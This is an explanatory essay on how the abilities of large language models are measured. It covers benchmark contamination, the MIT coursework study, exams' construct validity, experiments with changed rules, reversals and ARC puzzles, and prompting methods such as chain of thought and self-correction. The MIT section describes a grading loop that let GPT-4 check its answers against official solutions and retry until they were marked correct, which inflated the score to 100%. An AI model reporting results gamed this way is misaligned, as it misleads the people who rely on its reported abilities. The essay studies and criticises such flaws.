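Researchers can also write new questions modeled on an old benchmark and see whether scores fall. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, did this for GSM-8K, the set of grade-school math problems whose practice material had been part of GPT-4's training. They hired people to write a new set of 1,205 problems, called GSM1k, without help from any language model.

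The comparison only works if the new problems are no harder than the old ones, so the team tested this. When they mixed one new problem with four old ones, people picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, barely better than the 20% expected by chance. In 15-minute sessions, people solved an average of 4.4 new problems and 4.1 old ones. Two language models that were older than GSM-8K did about equally well on both sets.

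The worst-affected models did about 8% worse on the new problems. Microsoft's Phi models and most of the French company Mistral's models scored lower at almost every size, while the scores of GPT, Claude and Gemini models dropped little or not at all. Models that were more likely to generate the original questions tended to have larger drops, which suggests that some had partly memorized the test. Phi-2 dropped 6% but still solved more than half of the new problems.

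Developers of the leading models may have filtered test questions out of their training data more carefully. Zhang and colleagues thought it more likely that strong models learn to do the arithmetic even if they have also seen the test. Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family whose score did not drop, and the company had no obvious reason to filter the data for that model alone.

Text matching would have revealed little about whether the training data contained reworded exam questions. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the training data of Olmo 3, an open model, for passages that pose the same problem as a test question in different words. They found at least one for 76% of the Codeforces problems they examined, and for every problem in MBPP, a benchmark of short Python exercises. OpenAI's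 50-character check caught 6.5% of the Codeforces copies and 0.27% of the MBPP copies. Some of these copies are hard to avoid, since any large collection of Python code will include a function that flattens a nested list, one of the MBPP exercises. But OpenAI's figure of 0% for the bar exam does not rule out reworded questions in the training data.

A review of 55 studies, cited in *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), found no method for detecting contamination that works consistently across types of contamination and levels of access to a model. Testing a model on reworded questions helps somewhat. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy and Karmakar (2026) took 100 questions from MMLU and replaced the names of key people and things with indirect descriptions. The scores of six models fell by an average of seven points. GPT-4o's score did not fall,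 but it had also written the new versions, which may have helped it.

### The perfect score on MIT coursework

In one notorious case, the test procedure leaked the answers. In June 2023 the paper *Exploring the MIT Mathematics and EECS Curriculum Using Large Language Models* reported that GPT-4, with suitable prompts, got 100% on a test set of questions from MIT courses in mathematics, electrical engineering and computer science. Three MIT undergraduates, Raunak Chowdhuri, Neil Deshmukh and David Koplow, went through the questions that the researchers had released and soon found that the result could not be right, because some questions lacked the information needed to answer them.

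Some of the solved examples in the prompts were also nearly identical to the question GPT-4 was supposed to solve. The grading was a worse problem, because GPT-4 marked its own answers using the official solution, and if it marked one wrong, the program tried again with another prompt. On a multiple-choice question, a student who could keep guessing until the teacher said yes would also get full marks. A score produced this way is very little evidence of whether GPT-4 could have passed the courses.

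### Whether exams measure the same thing in a model

Even if the questions are new, the grading is fair and the comparison group is right, a test may lack construct validity, meaning that it does not measure the ability people take it to measure. The linguist Emily Bender raised this objection to giving human exams to language models. Narayanan and Kapoor built on it, arguing that professional exams give too much weight to subject knowledge and too little to practical skills, which are much harder to test in a standardized way. Knowledge is also what language models are best at. Martínez made the related point that people take the bar exam without books, while GPT-4 retains much of the text it was trained on.

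Narayanan and Kapoor also thought that a model could answer exam questions with shallower reasoning than a person needs, because its training data is so large that it has nearly always seen something similar. Having seen similar questions helps much less when a lawyer has to work out what a new court ruling means for a client. Bar exam questions resemble each other more than they resemble a lawyer's work, so training on old exams could raise a model's score on a new one without making the model much more useful.

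Spiesberger and colleagues later tested something close to this with MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning problems set in short stories. They reworded half the questions and mixed the copies into the training data of three small models, including each question about as often as they estimated such copies occur naturally. These models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the other half of the benchmark than models trained without the copies. In a separate experiment with a heavier dose of copies, the gain was about 20 points, but there was no improvement on a second set of detective stories. The second set may have been too hard to register a gain, since the model was close to guessing on it, so this result is weak evidence that the model had improved only at the one test. With Python exercises, the benefit did carry over to a related benchmark, where the score rose from 55% to 67%.

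The objection explains the jump from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 less well. Both models took the same exams, and Pokrywka and colleagues report that the training data for the mid-2023 versions of both ended in September 2021. If an exam gives too much weight to knowledge, it does so for both models. Martínez's corrections also lower GPT-3.5's bar exam score, from about the 10th percentile to the 2nd among first-time candidates, so the jump is still 60 percentile points. He called the improvement impressive, and arguably no less impressive than the one OpenAI reported.

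The better explanation for GPT-4's gain over GPT-3.5 on paywalled medical questions is that it knew more and could apply what it knew to a wider range of short problems. It may also have memorized more, but that explains the gain poorly. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept this and still say that the gain was in the skills that exams overweight. The size of the gain also depends on the exam. In *ChatGPT Participates in a Computer Science Exam* (2023), GPT-4 got 24 points out of 40, level with the average student and only 3.5 points above GPT-3.5, though the graders knew which answers were GPT-4's.

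Exam scores alone cannot show how far the improvement extends to professional work. Narayanan and Kapoor wanted researchers to study professionals using AI in their jobs. They thought comparing AI with professionals who could use the internet would be somewhat better than giving it an exam, but would still address the wrong question.

The corrections most weaken the view that the bar exam result was a sign GPT-4 had already reached a lawyer's level. On the grid that Morris and colleagues proposed, a 90th-percentile result would make GPT-4 an Expert at this one task. Measured against candidates who passed, the group closest to the grid's "skilled adults", it falls just short of Competent, and its essays score much lower. GPT-4's abilities were also too uneven for a high rating as a general system. It could top an economics class but failed every recent easy programming problem that Horace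 He gave it. The corrections do less to weaken forecasts based on the speed of improvement, because they lowered GPT-3.5's score too, but forecasters still had to show that the same speed would hold on tasks unlike exams.

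## Experiments with unfamiliar problems

Exams could not settle whether GPT-4 could solve problems unlike anything it had read. Researchers at Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, thought it could after testing an unfinished, text-only version before the model's release. In March 2023, Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues published their findings in *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a report of about 150 pages. They wrote that GPT-4 could reasonably be regarded as an "early (yet still incomplete)" form of AGI. Other researchers then ran controlled experiments. In several, they took a task that GPT-4 did well and changed a detail that should matter little to someone who understood the task.

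### Microsoft's "Sparks" report

Bubeck and colleagues gave GPT-4 odd requests that it was unlikely to have memorized answers to. They asked it how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail in a stable way, and it suggested arranging the eggs in a three-by-three grid on the book and resting the laptop on them. It proved in rhyming verse that there are infinitely many prime numbers. It also drew a crude unicorn by writing code in TikZ, a language for technical diagrams. When the team deleted the horn from the code and asked GPT-4 to add it back, it placed the horn on the head.

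GPT-4 failed mostly at tasks where the beginning of an answer depends on its end. It could not write a good short poem whose last line used the words of the first in reverse order, because it chose a first line that made no sense backwards. It failed a version of the Tower of Hanoi puzzle that takes five moves. It got sums such as 7 × 4 + 8 × 8 right 58% of the time when it had to answer at once, and far more often when it wrote out the steps. Bubeck and colleagues blamed these failures on the model producing text one token at a time, with no chance to go back.

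The report shows that GPT-4 could do these things at least once, but not how often, because the team chose tasks as it went along and had no matched set of familiar ones for comparison. Bubeck and colleagues acknowledged that their approach was subjective and informal. Outside researchers could not repeat the work because OpenAI never released the version the team tested and kept training the model afterwards. Nobody could search the training data for similar stacking puzzles or drawings either.

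### Familiar tasks with one rule changed

*Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) compared how well models did on 11 tasks and on versions of those tasks with one rule changed but the same method of solution. In base 9, for instance, a column carries when it reaches nine instead of ten, so 15 + 17 makes 33. Anyone who understands carrying can do this, if slowly. The table gives some of GPT-4's scores with a prompt to think step by step.

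| Task | Changed rule | Usual version | Changed version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | Base 9 instead of base 10 | 98.2% | 38.6% |
| Working out what a Python program does | Lists count from 1 instead of 0 | 73.5% | 24.8% |
| Judging whether a chess opening is legal | Knights and bishops swap starting places | 87.8% | 53.6% |
| Placing objects by compass direction | The map turns by 180 degrees | 98.0% | 9.0% |
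| Drawing logical conclusions | Premises contradict common sense | 98.8% | 82.7% |

Guessing would score 50% on the chess task. To check that GPT-4 had understood the new rules, Wu and colleagues also asked it easier questions, such as which number follows another in base 9, and it got 90% of those right. It was better at addition in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11, which hardly anyone uses. When it answered directly, it scored 82% in base 8 and 23% in base 9. A general procedure for addition would not work so much better in base 8, so GPT-4 was probably relying on sums from its training data.

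It wasn't only reciting, though, since sixteen worked examples in the prompt raised its base 9 score to 88.4%. Models that did better on the usual tasks also tended to do better on the changed ones, and GPT-3.5 scored only 9.8% in base 9. A gap between usual and changed tasks that narrows as models improve is poor evidence for forecasting a limit on their abilities. Wu and colleagues placed models on a continuum between reasoning and reciting. They didn't test people, and conceded that people might also do worse on the changed tasks under time pressure.

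### Longer multiplications

*Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) made tasks longer rather than less familiar. GPT-4 got 59% of three-digit by three-digit multiplications right, and its accuracy fell to almost zero as the numbers grew. To test whether lack of training was the cause, the team trained GPT-3 further on about 1.8 million multiplications. It became nearly perfect at the sizes it was trained on but failed at larger ones. It still failed at them when the training examples included the full working, and when a $50,000 run continued long after the model had stopped improving on the trained sizes.

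Wrong answers were often partly right. The last digit of 347 × 286 depends only on 7 × 6, so a model can learn to produce it without learning to multiply, and the leading digits are also fairly easy to guess. Dziri and colleagues concluded that models match parts of a calculation to parts they have seen before. Models that wrote out their working still failed on larger problems, so it is not a strong objection that few people could multiply such numbers in their heads. A better one is that the team could run the training experiments only on GPT-3, which was already three years old.

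### Facts in reverse

A person who learns that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman in space can also say who the first woman in space was. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, found that language models often can't make this kind of reversal. The researchers further trained GPT-3 on invented facts, each in 30 different wordings. One such fact was that the composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne. The model answered correctly 96.7% of the time when a question followed the order of the training sentences, but only 0.1% of the time when it reversed that order. When the training sentences put the name first and the model was then given only the description, it assigned the correct name no higher probability than a random one.

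GPT-4 showed a similar pattern with real people. It could name the parents of well-known celebrities 79% of the time. When the team asked for the child of each parent in the resulting 1,573 pairs, GPT-4 got 33% right, even though one right answer in ten tries counted as a success. It could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but could not name her son. The test with real people is weaker evidence, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order appeared in the training data.

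A model can easily reverse a fact that is in its prompt. The failure therefore lies in how training stores facts, and we can infer little from it about whether a model can reason about text it is given. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) traced part of the failure to the training objective. GLM, which is trained to fill in gaps as well as predict the next token, scored about 80% on a reversal task where Llama scored zero.

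### Plans with renamed actions

*On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (Valmeekam, Sreedharan, Kambhampati and colleagues, 2023) used Blocksworld, one of the oldest test problems in AI. In Blocksworld, a hand must rearrange colored blocks into a given stack, lifting one block at a time and only when nothing is on top of it. The prompt stated all the rules and gave one solved example. GPT-4 produced a working plan for 34.3% of 600 problems with three to five blocks, while people did much better.

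The group then gave the actions and conditions misleading names. The hand might now "attack" an object or "feast" it from another, but the rules stayed logically the same, and planning software would solve both versions equally well. GPT-4's success rate fell to 4.3%, and to 2% when the names were random strings. People might also find the renamed version frustrating, and the group tested its human volunteers only on the plain one. But the renaming can't explain GPT-4's low score on the plain version. GPT-4 improved when a separate program pointed out the errors in its plans and prompted it to try again.

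### The case for new ideas

François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, had designed a test of unfamiliar problems in 2019. Each puzzle in his Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, shows a few pairs of colored grids. The solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second and apply it to a new grid. Each puzzle has a different rule, based on simple notions such as objects, counting and symmetry, so knowledge of the world is little help. People found most of the puzzles manageable, but GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model of 2024, solved about 5%.

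Chollet used the test to separate skill from intelligence, which he defined as efficiency in learning new skills. With enough training data, a developer can train a model to be skilled at almost any task, so on his view a rising exam score need not reflect any gain in intelligence. More training covers more cases, but new ones keep arising, and a model that can handle only cases similar to those it has seen will keep failing on some of them. In 2024 he complained that OpenAI had "basically set back progress to AGI by five to 10 years" by drawing the field into language models (Afifi-Sabet, 2026, *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*).

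Gary Marcus thought neural networks failed because they lacked symbols, meaning rules that work for any input. "If A is B, then B is A" is such a rule, and Berglund and colleagues had found that GPT-3 failed to apply it to what it learned. Marcus wanted hybrids that combine networks with explicit rules and models of the world. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, objected to the training task itself. He argued that most of what a child knows about how objects behave is not in any text, so a machine should learn a model of the world largely from video and plan by predicting what its actions would do.

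Together these arguments explain the experiments well. A model that imitates the surface of solutions should fail when a rule changes, a sum gets larger or an action gets a new name. People who expected scaling to work replied that GPT-4 failed less than GPT-3.5 on nearly all of these tests. The main disagreement was over whether the remaining gap would keep closing.

### Whether errors compound

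LeCun also had a mathematical argument that it would not. Suppose a model makes an error at each step with probability *e*, and one error ruins the answer. The chance of getting through *n* steps is then

P(success) = (1 − e)ⁿ

If each step has a 1% chance of error, all the steps are right about 37% of the time in a 100-step chain and less than 1% of the time in a 500-step chain. Since a language model produces every answer as a chain of tokens, LeCun thought long answers were bound to go wrong. Dziri and colleagues reached a similar conclusion for abstract versions of their tasks, in which an early mistake affects everything after it.

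The formula assumes that errors are independent. If a model makes no errors on half of its problems and makes errors on 2% of steps in the other half, its average error rate is still 1%, but it completes about 57% of 100-step problems. The formula also assumes that errors are never corrected. If the model or a checking program catches and fixes nine errors in ten, the rate of uncorrected errors falls to 0.1%, and the model completes about 90% of 100-step problems. Whether the models of 2023 could find their own errors is a separate experimental question, but Valmeekam and colleagues had already shown that outside feedback helped.

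Even on LeCun's assumptions, the argument sets no fixed limit on task length. With an error rate of *e* per step, a model has a 50% chance of completing roughly 0.69/*e* steps, which is 69 steps at a 1% error rate and 690 at 0.1%. LeCun had identified a real obstacle to long tasks, but he needed a further reason to think that error rates would stop falling.

### How the failures stand in 2026

Chollet's puzzles are the best record of progress because the foundation he co-founded to run the tests, ARC Prize, has twice added a harder version.

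| Version | What the solver must do | Early result | Best model in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | Infer a rule from a few pairs of grids | GPT-4o, about 5% | 98.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (2025) | The same, with more complex rules | Best contest entry of 2025, 24% | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 (2026) | Discover the rules and goal of a game by playing it | GPT-5.5, 0.43% | 100% |

Reasoning models eventually scored well on the first version of ARC-AGI. According to *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025), a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 75% at $200 per puzzle, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro later matched that score for about 50 cents per puzzle. Chollet (2025), in *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, still held that large-scale pretraining had "plateaued on true generalization". He meant next-token training alone, and the results were consistent with this, since the gains had come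 largely from what developers added to that training. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Prize 2025*, singled out programs that improve an answer to each puzzle over repeated rounds.

The leading models beat the second version within about a year. The contest, which requires programs to run offline on modest hardware, took slightly longer. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed the 85% needed for the grand prize and that the winner, Yi-Chia Chen, scored 91.25%. The title of The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025) suggests that some of the progress may reflect practice on this type of puzzle. The ARC Prize scores are consistent with this. An October version of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 78% on ARC-AGI-2 but under 6% on ARC-AGI-3.

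Early results on ARC-AGI-3 looked like those from 2023. People can solve all of its games, while the first models tested scored below 1%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* found that models often identified an action's local effect correctly but drew the wrong conclusion about how the game worked. The low scores were partly due to the test program, which discarded a model's reasoning between moves. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how GPT-5.6 performed when that reasoning was kept and long histories were condensed.

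In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on the test with its reasoning preserved and 62.7% when it could keep only its own written notes, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. With its reasoning preserved, it needed fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected AI to still need more moves than people even after it could finish the games.

In the experiments with changed rules, Wu and colleagues told GPT-4 the new rule and it still slipped back into the old one, whereas Astra had to work out rules that nobody had told it. Planning had already improved by 2024, when the Arizona State group found in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* that o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, solved nearly all the plain Blocksworld problems and about half of the renamed ones. The amount of reasoning it wrote did not rise with the amount of search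 a problem required, so it was evidently not working like conventional planning software.

Mathematics is the hardest test of long chains of reasoning, and an open problem has no published solution to recall. By July 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had proved the cycle double cover conjecture, which dates from the 1970s. The conjecture is that in any network that stays connected when any single link is cut, one can choose loops that together use every link exactly twice. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on the top tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems. OpenAI's agents reached the Navier–Stokes result in September after a much longer effort, and a computer checked the proof. At least in mathematics, these results refute the prediction that systems built on language models would fail to reach original research. They also show that errors need not accumulate over a long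 argument when something can catch them.

The reversal curse is the weakness with the least evidence of having been fixed. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, found that it persisted even with trillions of training tokens, because many facts appear rarely in the data. They also found that training on reversed text as well as the original helped a great deal. A model that can look up a fact needs this training less, because it can reverse facts in its prompt. Success at ARC or in mathematics is not evidence that the underlying weakness is gone.

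### What the skeptics say now

Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called the ARC-AGI-3 result "*extraordinarily* vindicating". Astra had recorded each game's objects, positions and rules in its own compact notation, which is close to the symbolic world model he had long asked for. His old opponents could equally say that a neural network learned to do this without anyone building the symbols in. OpenAI has not published enough about how Astra works to show which interpretation is right.

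Explicit rules do help in some systems. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger scored 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles without a neural network. When they added their program to the previous year's winning network, they scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard. Systems built around language models score much higher. In *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, Frieder (2026) reached 87.22% on ARC-AGI-2 and 75.56% on ARC-AGI-3 with an open model. Frieder credits many complementary design and training choices rather than any one component.

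The need for new ideas was a poor reason to expect a long wait. The skeptics of 2023 can fairly say that next-token prediction alone did not get this far, since developers also trained models with reinforcement learning on reasoning, let them work for longer and improved their memory. But if those count as the missing ideas, the companies that were scaling language models produced them within about three years. LeCun, who left Meta at the end of 2025 to start a company that builds world models, seems unpersuaded.

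ARC Prize does not call Astra an AGI, because the organization's games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world. Marcus likewise expects "loads of problems" on open-ended tasks and better results where a computer can check the answer. Epoch AI's November trial on its own research tasks supports his expectation so far.

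## Prompting experiments: step-by-step work, repeated sampling and self-checking

GPT-4 did better on several unfamiliar problems when it wrote out its steps or when a separate program pointed out its errors. Researchers had been studying such effects since early 2022, changing only the prompt or the number of times they ran the trained model. People who expected human-level AI soon took these gains as a sign that test scores understated what existing models could do. That argument is weaker when the person writing the prompt has supplied part of the solution.

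### Writing out the steps

An ordinary few-shot prompt shows a model some questions with only their final answers. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) rewrote the answers to eight such questions to include the steps leading to the result. They called these steps a chain of thought. Prompting with the rewritten examples raised the score of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, from 17.9% to 56.9% on the GSM8K math problems.

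The method helped only models with roughly 100 billion parameters or more. Smaller ones wrote fluent but illogical steps and often did worse than they did without it. The method brought little or no gain on problems that take a single step to solve. Wei and colleagues also read 50 wrong solutions by LaMDA, another Google model, and found that 46% were correct apart from a slip such as a miscalculation or a missing step. The rest contained errors in understanding the problem or were incoherent.

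Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, prompted models to reason in steps without showing them solved examples. They added "Let's think step by step" after the question, let the model write out its reasoning, and then used a second prompt to get the final answer. This raised the score of a version of GPT-3 on GSM-8K from 10.4% to 40.7%. With eight solved examples in the prompt, the model scored 15.6% if the examples gave only the answers and 48.7% if they included written reasoning. On a benchmark of common-sense questions, which seldom need several steps, the added sentence lowered the score from 68.8% to 64.6%.

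That sentence contains no information about how to solve a math problem, so the ability it brought out must already have been in the model. This is the best evidence from the prompting experiments that plain test scores understated what models could do.

### Why steps help

A transformer passes each token through a fixed number of layers (96 in GPT-3). If the model has to answer immediately, any calculation whose steps depend on one another must fit into those layers. When the model writes down an intermediate result, that result becomes part of its input, and later passes can build on it.

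Wei and colleagues also tested whether step-by-step work helps only by giving the model extra passes or by helping it recall relevant knowledge. They first prompted models to write a row of dots, as long as the equation the problem required, before answering. The dots gave the model extra passes but carried no intermediate result from one pass to the next, and the models did no better than when they answered directly. Writing the reasoning after the answer didn't help either, so the steps did more than help the model recall relevant knowledge.

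Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much intermediate steps can add in principle. Suppose someone hides a ball under one of five cups and swaps pairs of cups many times. If some widely believed conjectures about computation hold, no transformer that answers immediately can track the ball through arbitrarily long series of swaps. A transformer can solve this problem if it writes a number of steps proportional to the length of the input, and so can it solve every other problem that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can solve. A number of steps that grows only with the logarithm of the input length, about ten for a thousand tokens, adds little.

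Their general result concerns CoT(*t*(*n*)), the set of problems that some transformer can solve by writing *t*(*n*) tokens when the input is *n* tokens long:

TIME(t(n)) ⊆ CoT(t(n)) ⊆ TIME(t(n)² + n²)

TIME is the set of problems that a Turing machine, the standard simple model of a computer, can solve in the given number of steps. The left-hand side means that a transformer can imitate such a machine by writing one token for each of its steps. The right-hand side, which ignores logarithmic factors, is an upper limit on what a transformer can solve by writing that many tokens. If the number of tokens may grow as any fixed power of *n*, transformers can solve exactly the problems that ordinary computers solve in polynomial time.

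In *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) proved a similar result for basic mathematics, showing that a transformer of constant size can solve the problems they studied if it writes out the derivation. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) notes that, in essentially all known results, transformers without written steps are still limited to a small class of problems, while unlimited steps let them simulate any Turing machine.

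These theorems apply to idealized transformers with suitable parameters, which training may not find. Dziri and colleagues trained GPT-3 on multiplications with the full working, and it still failed on longer ones. *CoT is Not True Reasoning, It Is Just a Tight Constraint* (2025) argues that a chain of thought merely leads a model to imitate patterns of reasoning from its training data. That fits GPT-4's poor score on base 9 addition even when it was prompted to think step by step. But a model that imitates long addition correctly has also done the addition, so the imitation view is mainly a reason to expect failures on unfamiliar procedures.

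### Splitting problems and searching for solutions

Least-to-most prompting first asks the model to split a problem into easier ones, then has it solve them in order, with each new prompt including the earlier answers. *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zhou, Schärli and colleagues, 2022) tested this on SCAN, a benchmark that requires turning commands such as "look thrice after jump" into lists of actions. On commands that needed longer lists of actions, a version of GPT-3 scored 16.2% with chain-of-thought prompting and 99.7% with least-to-most prompting. Earlier neural networks without built-in symbolic rules had failed at such commands even after training on thousands of examples.

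However, the researchers had chosen their 14 examples of translated commands to cover the whole command language, and eight more examples showed how to split a command. GPT-3 could reliably follow a procedure that people had worked out, but it didn't have to find one itself. On GSM-8K, where problems don't all split in the same way, the method raised the score only from 60.9% to 62.4%. The score rose more on problems with five or more steps, from 39.1% to 45.2%. If a person wrote the breakdown by hand, the model could solve nearly every problem it had missed. Zhou and colleagues acknowledged that someone who has broken a math problem down correctly has more or less solved it.

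In *Tree of Thoughts*, Yao, Yu and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 look for the steps itself. Their main test was the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. For example, 4, 9, 10 and 13 give (10 − 4) × (13 − 9). At each of three steps, GPT-4 proposed several ways to combine two of the remaining numbers. It then rated each result three times as sure, maybe or impossible, and a program kept the five best.

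| Method, with GPT-4 on 100 hard games | Solved |
|---|---|
| Direct answer | 7.3% |
| One chain of thought | 4.0% |
| Most common answer among 100 chains | 9.0% |
| At least one correct answer among 100 chains | 49% |
| Tree search, keeping one option per step | 45% |
| Tree search, keeping five options per step | 74% |

About 60% of the single chains went wrong in the first step, and an ordinary chain gives the model no organized way to go back. The tree search used about 5,500 tokens per game and the 100 chains about 6,700, so its lead did not come from generating more text. It cost more, at $0.74 per game compared with $0.47, partly because it sent more prompts.

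The result also depended on the model, since GPT-3.5 solved only 19% of the games with the same search. When GPT-4 proposed the steps and GPT-3.5 rated them, they solved 64%, but only 31% with the roles reversed, so good proposals mattered more than good ratings. The Game of 24 suits this method unusually well because there are few possible moves and dead ends are often easy to spot. On GSM-8K, a simpler form of the search raised GPT-4's score from 86% to 90%, a gain of four questions out of 100.

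### Voting over repeated attempts

A language model picks each token partly at random, so it can solve the same problem in different ways. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022), Wang, Wei and colleagues sampled 40 chains of thought for each question and took the most common final answer, which raised PaLM's score on GSM-8K from 56.5% to 74.4%. The method needs no further training, but it works only when a program can tell whether two answers are the same.

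Suppose each attempt is right with probability 0.6, independently of the others. A strict majority of five attempts is then right with probability

10(0.6)³(0.4)² + 5(0.6)⁴(0.4) + (0.6)⁵ ≈ 0.68

If attempts are independent and each is right with probability 0.6, the majority answer from 41 attempts is right about 90% of the time. If that probability is 0.4, a majority of five is right only 32% of the time, and adding attempts lowers that figure. In practice the right answer can win with less than half the votes, because wrong answers to a math problem tend to differ from each other.

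Errors are rarely independent, though. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time on half the questions and 30% of the time on the other half, because it tends to misread those in the same way. Its average is still 60%. Taking the majority answer from five attempts gives the right answer on 99% of the easier questions and 16% of the harder ones, so voting slightly lowers the average, to 58%.

The Game of 24 results show shared errors. If every chain had a 4% chance of success on every game, at least one of 100 chains would be correct in 98% of games. The actual figure was 49%, so there must have been many games that GPT-4 almost never solved this way. Voting picked the right answer in only 9% of games, although at least one chain had found it in 49%.

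A model that could recognize its own correct solutions would do much better than a vote. Wang and colleagues tried weighting each answer by the probability the model assigned to the whole solution, but this did no better than counting votes. The models assigned about the same probability to right and wrong solutions.

### Criticism with and without outside feedback

Two methods from March 2023 seemed to show that models could find their own mistakes. In the first, Self-Refine, a model writes a draft, criticizes it in response to a second prompt, and revises it, for up to four rounds. Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023) tested it on seven tasks. In the dialogue task, judges preferred GPT-4's revised replies to its first drafts by about three to one. Revision also raised the share of programs that GPT-4 managed to speed up from 27.3% to 36.0%.

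In mathematics, Self-Refine raised GPT-4's score only from 92.9% to 93.1%. ChatGPT's feedback on 94% of the problems was that everything looked good. When an outside source told the model which answers were wrong, its score rose by more than five points, so the models could evidently fix some errors but seldom noticed them.

In Reflexion, the other method, after each failed attempt the model writes a note about what went wrong, and a program adds the latest notes to the next prompt. *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) reports a score of 91% on HumanEval, a benchmark of short Python functions, where GPT-4 alone had scored 80%. The method raised accuracy by 20 points on 100 questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from several Wikipedia articles. In a simulated household, a GPT-3 agent completed 130 of 134 tasks over repeated tries.

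In each case, the model got some information from outside itself. On HumanEval it wrote its own tests, but a computer ran the code and returned the results. In the household tasks, a simple rule stopped the agent when it kept repeating an action or had taken more than 30 actions. On HotpotQA, the program compared each answer with the correct one and let the model try again if it was wrong. Someone who needed the question answered wouldn't have the correct answer to compare with. The written notes also helped, because a version that saw only its last attempt gained eight points less.

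Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, measured how much self-correction depended on access to the correct answers. They first used the correct answers to stop the process as soon as the model was right. Then they removed them, so the model had to decide whether to change its answer.

| Model and benchmark | First answer | Retries guided by the correct answer | Two rounds of review without it |
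|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, GSM-8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonsenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0% | 59.0% | 43.0% |
| GPT-3.5, GSM-8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonsenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0% | 29.0% | 25.0% |

When the models checked their own work without access to the correct answers, every score fell. On GSM-8K, GPT-3.5 kept its original answer about three-quarters of the time. When it did change an answer, it was more likely to make a right answer wrong than to correct a wrong one.

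The gains with the correct answers may not involve much correction either. CommonsenseQA has five options per question. A program that replaced GPT-3.5's wrong answers with random picks from the remaining options would find half of the missing answers in two tries and score about 88%, compared with GPT-3.5's 89.7%. The grading in the MIT coursework study had the same flaw.

The experiment is better evidence that self-review didn't help than that it made the answers worse. Some prompts included an instruction to find problems with the answer, which suggests that it has some. With a more neutral request to verify the answer, the accuracy of GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4, fell only from 91.5% to 91.0% on GSM-8K, a difference of one question in 200.

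Huang and colleagues also found a simpler explanation for one of Self-Refine's successes. The task was to write text using 20 to 30 given words, but the first prompt did not make clear that all of them were required, whereas in the feedback prompt the model was asked which were missing. When they put the full instruction in the first prompt, GPT-3.5 included 81.8% of the words in its first draft, compared with the 67.0% Madaan and colleagues had reported after revision. Revising the better draft lowered the figure to 75.1%.

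Kaya Stechly and colleagues at Arizona State University reached a similar conclusion in *GPT-4 Doesn't Know It's Wrong* (2023). They asked GPT-4 to color the points of a network so that no two linked points matched, a task whose answers a program can easily check. GPT-4 was poor at checking its own colorings, and its criticism did not improve its answers. An outside checker did help, mainly because GPT-4 got more attempts and the checker could identify a correct one. The content of the checker's feedback on errors made little difference.

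Differences in where the feedback came from explain much of the conflict between the studies. GPT-4 could make good use of a failed test and could judge whether a reply was dull or impolite, but it could not reliably tell whether its own reasoning was sound. This is relevant to LeCun's argument about compounding errors, because a 2023 model working alone on a long problem had no dependable way to catch its mistakes.

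### Training a model to check

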